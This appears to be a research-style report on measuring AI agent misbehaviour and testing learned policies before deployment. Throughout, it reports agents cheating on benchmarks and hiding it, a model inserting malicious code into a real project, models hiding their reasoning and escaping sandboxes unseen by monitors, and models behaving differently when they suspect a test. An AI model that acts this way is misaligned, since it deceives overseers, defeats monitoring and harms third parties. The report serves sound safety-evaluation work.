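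Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
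| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Like average return, the average also hides how failures are distributed. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. An owner could perhaps prevent the first agent's cheating by keeping it away from that kind of task, but this wouldn't work for the second. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps distinguish the two cases. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself.

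Cheating can greatly inflate a pass rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security puzzles where the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some agents searched the web for published solutions or read the flag from the files that ran the test. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating.

A prompt that listed the forbidden methods and warned of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but Kouremetis reports that stricter wording made four models cheat more. Some of those increases may be due to chance, because each of the 22 models attempted each of the 23 tasks only once under each of the three prompts (1,518 runs in total).

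The wording can also determine whether an action is cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to a computer with a strong chess program installed and told it that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. The model used the program in all 20 attempts and never said so in its final answer. When Minh Hoang added that "your own ability" means what the model can work out for itself, it used the program in none of five attempts.

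A model trained to use tools could reasonably have read the first prompt as allowing them, so the 20 attempts are weak evidence of intent to deceive. The model's failure to mention the chess program is harder to excuse, because someone reading only the results would have credited the model with 19 wins and a draw.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Counting cases of cheating requires reading long records of what the agents did. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 transcripts of agents doing scientific research, averaging 92 steps each. People wrote the criteria, and a language model, called a judge, applied them.

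Experts first read complete transcripts and noted every fault they saw. They grouped the faults into 45 patterns, such as a report that describes a method the agent never ran. Three experts then labelled 50 transcripts independently and revised the definitions over five rounds, until they agreed well. Agreement here means Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

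where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experts reached 0.85.

Fei and colleagues checked two judges against the experts' labels. One read the transcript in a single pass. The other could also open the agent's files and run its code, and had to cite evidence for every fault under a fixed set of criteria.

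| Measure, for the 45 patterns | Single-pass judge | Judge with files and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Precision: share of reported faults that were real | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Recall: share of real faults that it reported | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The first row makes both judges look better than they are, because most patterns are absent from most transcripts. The published figures imply that about 68% of labels would match by chance alone. Even the better judge missed about one fault in five, and about one in seven of its reports was wrong.

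Fei and colleagues credit the improvement to the files. That makes sense for a fault such as a made-up result, which may leave no trace in the report. But the better judge also had stricter criteria and a program that sent weak analyses back, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three. The experts had also refined their categories on the same 50 transcripts, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

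Precision depends on how common the fault is, so a figure from one set of transcripts may not apply to another. Suppose a judge catches 81% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, it flags 81 cheats and 99 honest runs, and more than half of its accusations are false. An evaluator who knows both error rates can still recover the true rate. With $f$ the share of honest runs flagged and $r$ the recall,

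$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.018 - 0.01}{0.81 - 0.01} = 1\%$$

This works for the overall rate but doesn't show which accusations are right, so someone has to read the flagged runs. In its own search for cheating, the US standards agency NIST had people confirm each successful case its software found. It warns that the software may have missed some.

Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody reads the runs the judge passed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a model judge that labels whole transcripts and single actions, then tested it on cheats people had found by hand. AISI treats its results as lower bounds. Even the estimate of missed cases may be too low, since the cheats people find by hand are probably the more obvious ones.

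Another approach is to plant opportunities to cheat in the task so that a program can detect when the agent takes one. Efroni (2026) does this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a set of computing tasks, because human reviewers and model judges can both be unreliable. The program reliably detects cheating that uses the planted opportunities, but it does not count cheats that nobody anticipated.

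### Finding the decision that caused a failure

A model judging a failed task can sound convincing when it names the step that went wrong, but replaying the run shows whether it was right. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a simulated back office of an online retailer, where small language models did jobs such as working out compensation for late deliveries. They gave each failed run to a second model, the diagnoser, and told it that the run had failed but not why. It had to name one step to change and the action to take instead.

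The software then restored the office to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. It did this five times. As a control, it also replayed the agent's original action five times from the same point, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The score is the difference:

$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

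If the new action leads to four successes and the original to one, the repair is worth 60 percentage points, not 80.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on diagnosing 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. The best model scored 51.3 points, which means it left roughly half of the failures unrepaired on average. Five failures were not repaired by any model. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered one model's score by 15.2 points in a separate test.

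Replay is a stricter test than agreement with human labels. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work showing that on existing benchmarks, a program that always picks the last step as the one at fault matches the labels 67–96% of the time. On their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

A successful repair doesn't always identify the original mistake. If an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 10 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting the refund repairs the run, even though the problem began at step 10. Some failures also take two changes to repair, and this method allows only one.

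The benchmark is also a favourable setting for diagnosis. Its simulator can restore any earlier state exactly, and the researchers replayed the original action and kept only failures that rarely turned into successes. Replaying a run on the live internet would be much harder, because websites change and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### What the agent's own words add

A network defender's trajectory contains only readings and actions, but a language-model agent's transcript may also contain its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, in which it plans before it acts. Reviewers can use this reasoning to tell whether an agent misunderstood a rule or understood it and broke it. In AISI's cheating tests, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions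 for itself, details that the actions alone would not have revealed.

Written reasons are also outputs of the model, and they may not describe what produced the action. In an extreme case, the sepsis treatment system wrote its rationale after another program had picked the dose. In a more typical case, during a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project whose maintainers were not involved in the test.

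In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, which suggests that this belief did not cause the attacks. The model also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

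Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps in the same way, by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour changed. The result here isn't conclusive, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it, but it is a good reason not to accept the written excuse. The answers models give afterwards are no more dependable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

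A model's written reasoning may also leave out more than it used to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest tests, describes mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take the student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out content they were told to omit from their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

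Reviewers who see only an agent's actions can miss harmful behavior. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, while a monitor watched without access to their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

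Transcripts are still useful. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped or deceived, reports none in which the agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in such a collection.

### Agents that suspect a test

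Like a conventional policy, a language model can overfit to its simulator, but it can also write that it thinks it is in a simulator. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

A model may act differently when it detects no signs of a test, so test results are weaker evidence of how it will act in use. Suppose 1,000 test runs contain no misconduct. If the runs were representative of use, the true rate would probably be below about 0.3%. But if the model detected signs of a test in 96% of them, only about 40 runs show how it acts otherwise, and finding no misconduct in 40 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

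That calculation makes the worst-case assumption that a model's behaviour when it suspects a test is no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. A model may mention that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It may also suspect a test during real work, which would make the two settings more alike than they seem. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in the transcript, especially if it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

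The error can also go in either direction. A model that expects a grader may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its victims are simulated may behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned one while it was attacking real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

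In the follow-up to the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also voiced more suspicion that it was a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Comparing runs with and without voiced suspicion would help, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and when 96% of runs include voiced suspicion, few without it are left to compare.

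Evidence from real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, which is one argument for releasing a model in stages. Most of the public evidence so far is rough. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. A language model classified 45 of them as reports of test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the total number of tasks behind them is unknown, so they show what users say goes wrong but not how often.

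## How much evidence a decision to deploy needs

A test can show how often an agent fails, unlike a collection of user complaints, because the tester counts the episodes as well as the failures. The rarer failures must be, the more episodes the tester needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in each episode with an unknown probability $p$, independently of the other episodes. Its chance of completing $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean episodes, the tester can work out how high $p$ could be if such a record still had a 5% chance of occurring:

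$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a policy has no failures in $n$ independent episodes, its failure rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes. The testing tool in *ProbTest* (2025) ran trained agents 299 times for one property and 2,995 times for others, the exact numbers needed to rule out failure rates of 1% and 0.1% at the same confidence level.

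The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under 0.3%. At the higher rate, a system that runs 1,000 episodes a day would fail almost three times a day. A policy also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 200,000, half of what the owner allows, the policy has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 episodes without a failure.

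When failures occur, an exact formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound replaces the rule of three. One failure in 1,000 episodes raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in an acceptance test for buyers who can't see inside a vendor's policy. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, and the buyer accepts the policy only if this limit is at most 5%.

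One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. It did not pass the test because the upper confidence limit on its failure rate was 5.1%, which was too high. The researchers had made the test stricter because they tested each policy under nine noise settings, and each extra setting adds another chance of passing by luck. With a single setting at their 90% confidence level, the upper limit would have been about 4.9%, low enough to pass.

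Counting both task failures and safety failures mattered more, since a policy for a simulated walking robot failed its task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. The same number of episodes gave only a weak guarantee about average reward. One policy averaged 26.45 in testing, but the guaranteed minimum for its true average was −273.54, because the formula used for rewards assumes only that they lie within a very wide range.

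### When the conditions change

The rule of three applies only to one frozen policy in conditions like those of the test, and only if the episodes are independent. On the original attack schedule, neither Agent B nor the attacker acts randomly, so a thousand episodes would all be identical.

Even a good result from thousands of different episodes may not hold when the environment changes. In GS and colleagues' tests, a policy for steering a simulated robot to a goal passed with a failure rate of 2.9%, but it failed in 68% of episodes after they added noise to its observations and actions.

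A retrained policy is a new policy and needs its own test. Each test carries a risk of approving an unsafe policy, and these risks add up. If a developer accepts a 5% risk for every update, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) divides one fixed risk allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. With a total allowance of 5%, keeping the 0.3% limit on the failure rate would take about 1,230 episodes without a failure for the first policy, 1,600 for the second and 1,830 for the third. The number grows slowly, but the developer has to run a new set of episodes after every update.

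A test record with no successes is also weaker evidence of safety if the agent can try repeatedly in deployment. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each one. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, which the test can't check. An agent that recognises tests and holds back would violate that assumption.

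As with the boundary tests in Super Mario, faults found by targeted search don't give a failure rate for normal use. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests of robot policies around the conditions where a policy succeeds half the time. The test results would be the same whether such conditions made up one in 1,000 episodes of normal use, adding 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, or a fifth of them, adding 10 points. A search that finds no faults doesn't justify the $3/n$ limit either, because its episodes are not a random sample of normal use.

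Search-based testing is still the better way to find rare faults. After repairing them, the developer can estimate the new policy's failure rate with a fresh random sample.

### Learning from another policy's records

Hospitals and buildings have years of records but often no accurate simulator. Off-policy evaluation uses these records of decisions made by a person or another policy to estimate the return a new policy would have earned. The estimated values in the dispute over the AI Clinician came from off-policy evaluation.

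The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With $N$ recorded episodes, where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}\right) G_i$$

If the new policy would take an action 90% of the time and the old one took it 30% of the time, the records contain a third as many examples of that action as the new policy would produce, so each one counts three times.

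*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example with 12 recorded episodes, each containing four decisions about whether to keep or replace an engine. The old policy chose between the two at random with equal probability. The new policy keeps engines with low mileage and replaces the others. The weight therefore doubles with each decision that matches the new policy and becomes 0 after any mismatch.

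| Episode | Decisions that match the new policy | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All four | 16 | 2.224 | 35.58 |
| 5 | 1st, 3rd and 4th | 0 | 1.504 | 0 |
| 12 | 2nd, 3rd and 4th | 0 | 1.939 | 0 |
| The other nine | Two or fewer | 0 | −1.720 to 1.488 | 0 |

Dividing 35.58 by 12 gives an estimate of 2.965, which is higher than both the true value of 2.050 and every return in the records. Eleven of the 12 episodes contribute nothing, so the estimate depends entirely on one episode that happened to match.

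Longer episodes make this much worse. With ten decisions, only one episode in 1,024 would match throughout, and 21 of Rawat's 40 simulated sets of records contained no complete match. Even if two policies with fixed rules have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout only about one 100-step episode in 38,000. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name, and *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with episode length.

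One remedy is to compare how often each policy reaches each situation, rather than whole sequences of actions. In another of Rawat's simulations, with 64 steps, this reduced the variance of the weights from 5.8 billion to about 6. The method works only if the recorded situation includes everything from the past that affects what happens next.

No weighting helps if the old policy never tried the new policy's actions, because the formula then divides by zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* that most buildings have this problem, since their controllers follow fixed rules. They instead fitted a simple model of a building to its records and ran ten new policies in the model. The estimates were off by an average of 1.84% for energy cost and 14.1% for comfort cost. Some true values lay outside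 the 95% intervals, which didn't account for errors in the form of the model. The test was also fairly easy, because all ten policies had learned by imitating the existing controller and the building was simulated.

Records are more useful when they are collected with evaluation in mind. Rawat describes a study of a phone app that decided at random whether to send inactive adults an activity suggestion, so its records contained both choices. Researchers used data from 37 people over 42 days to evaluate a policy of sending suggestions only when people were at home or at work. They estimated that this policy would add about 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, compared with sending no suggestions, but the 95% interval included zero.

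Tangri and Calliess use importance sampling to test a policy trained in a simulator against records from a safe controller already in use. A poor simulator doesn't weaken their guarantee, but the test may need more records. The importance weights must stay below a known maximum, so in practice the new policy has to stay close to the old one. The guarantee treats a policy as safe if its average cost is below a limit, so a policy that causes rare disasters could pass.

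### AMLAS-RL

A developer who has failure rates, estimates from records, tests of single decisions and measures of strategy still has to explain why together they justify deployment. Engineers in other safety-critical fields write this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument that ties each safety claim to evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a procedure for building a safety case, adapted from an earlier procedure, AMLAS, for systems that learn from labelled examples.

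AMLAS-RL has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. It does not divide evidence into micro and macro, so the division in the last column below is this report's suggestion.

| Stage | Evidence required | Micro and macro evidence that fits here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the agent's role, and safety requirements for the agent | Experts' lists of unacceptable actions and strategies |
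| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements in a form engineers can use | Limits on single actions and on behaviour measures |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the simulator or other source of experience, and plans for training, internal tests and independent verification | Test situations for both levels, some of them hidden from the developers |
| 4. Model learning | The policy, internal test results and a log that includes the reward function | Checks of the reward, unit tests and behaviour measures |
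| 5. Model verification | Results from a separate team | Searches for failures, expert review and failure rates from fresh episodes |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of faulty behaviour | Decisions and strategy in live use |

Imrie and colleagues argue that it is hard to define safe behaviour for single actions in reinforcement learning, and that developers should analyse sequences of steps. Their own example shows why both single actions and sequences matter. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. No single reverse movement is wrong, so a tester would need to measure something like the share of time it spends reversing. But if the vehicle crashes, the developers have to find the decision that led to the crash before they can block it.

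The simulated vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in hazardous zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in hazardous zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Independent, 500 missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
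| Independent, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle met the requirements in ordinary tests but not when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage. This result is a good reason to have a separate team run its own tests.

The internal result of 60.2% doesn't establish the required 60% success rate, because a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would score at least that high in over a fifth of such 1,000-mission tests. The 57.6% result could be bad luck, since it comes from only 250 missions. An average of 15.94 steps in hazardous zones doesn't show that the vehicle stays within 20 steps on each mission.

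The verification team also used formal model checking, with a simplified model built from 5,000 further missions. The published formulas swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so as printed they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the reported results make sense.

Imrie and colleagues did not carry out the sixth stage, and they left work on a physical robot for later. AMLAS-RL shows how to organise evidence, but their example doesn't show that following the method leads to better deployment decisions. GS and colleagues likewise say that their test in CORE-RL still needs a trial in a real deployment.

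### Cooling two real buildings

DeepMind and Google had used a policy to control real equipment before either of these procedures appeared. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments run with the building-services company Trane at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent chose settings for the chilled-water plant, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

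The team used the operators' knowledge mainly to set constraints. After long discussions with Trane and the facility managers, the team wrote 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings such as water temperature. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some of the rules conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the team noticed when the existing controller took sensible actions the agent was not allowed to take.

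The team had no accurate simulator, so it checked the agent's predictions. The agent picked actions by predicting their effect on energy use and on the readings that had to stay within limits. Early versions of the agent predicted energy use well without using the actions at all, because the existing controller had rarely varied its settings. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal this fault.

The team came to rely mainly on unit tests when deciding whether to deploy a new model. Each test took a recorded situation, changed one setting, such as running one chiller instead of two, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change expected from expert knowledge and past data. The team combined a few dozen of these tests into a single score. They also trained only on the agent's own records, which were about a tenth as large as the old controller's but contained more varied actions,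 partly because the agent deliberately tried uncertain but promising actions 5% of the time.

The existing controller ran the plant by default, and the agent took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the existing controller if the agent broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. The team or Trane could also turn the agent off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

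For three months at each site, the agent and the old controller ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

This is good evidence of savings in those conditions, but each site spent only about 45 days under the agent's control, which is too few to reveal much about rare accidents. Even if a site had no serious accidents in that time, by the rule of three the true rate could be up to about 6.5% a day. The team also retrained the agent every day, so it wasn't testing one fixed policy. The case for safety rested much more on the limits, the fallback and the fact that most mistakes in cooling a building can be corrected.

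### Live trials and irreversible harm

The cooling experiments suggest that a team can learn more from a limited live trial than from further simulation. The problems with drifting sensors and conflicting rules came up because the agent was working with real equipment. More simulated episodes lower the $3/n$ limit, but they repeat the simulator's errors.

The argument for a limited live trial is strong when failures do little harm and can be reversed. Suppose 1,000 simulated episodes without a failure support an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate per episode, and the simulator is accurate. A live trial of 100 episodes could still have up to a 26% chance of at least one failure. A building owner can accept that risk if a failure only leaves an office too warm for an afternoon. If a failure could kill a patient, the same evidence is far too little, and a trial small enough to be safe would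 reveal almost nothing about how rare such deaths are.

A fallback reduces harm only if it takes over in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) evaluates failure detectors partly by how early in an episode they raise the alarm. The alarm must leave the old controller enough time to act, possibly in a situation it has never encountered. In network defence, a fallback can restore a compromised server but can't recover stolen data.

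Developers can reduce the risk by starting with a trial in which the policy only makes recommendations and the old controller or a person acts. The trial lets experts find and review strange decisions at little risk, but it doesn't show what would have happened if someone had followed the advice. The policy can then take live control for short periods, limited to actions whose effects can be undone. The owner can extend these periods as the evidence grows, and go back a step after each significant change to the policy.

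If an action could cause irreversible harm, the agent should not be able to take it on its own. The cooling software removed forbidden settings before the agent chose, so those limits did not depend on what the agent had learned. Formal proof can support some such limits. In a hospital, a clinician could approve every dose, but this protects patients only if the clinician rejects the bad ones. A developer can check this before the trial by deliberately introducing faults.
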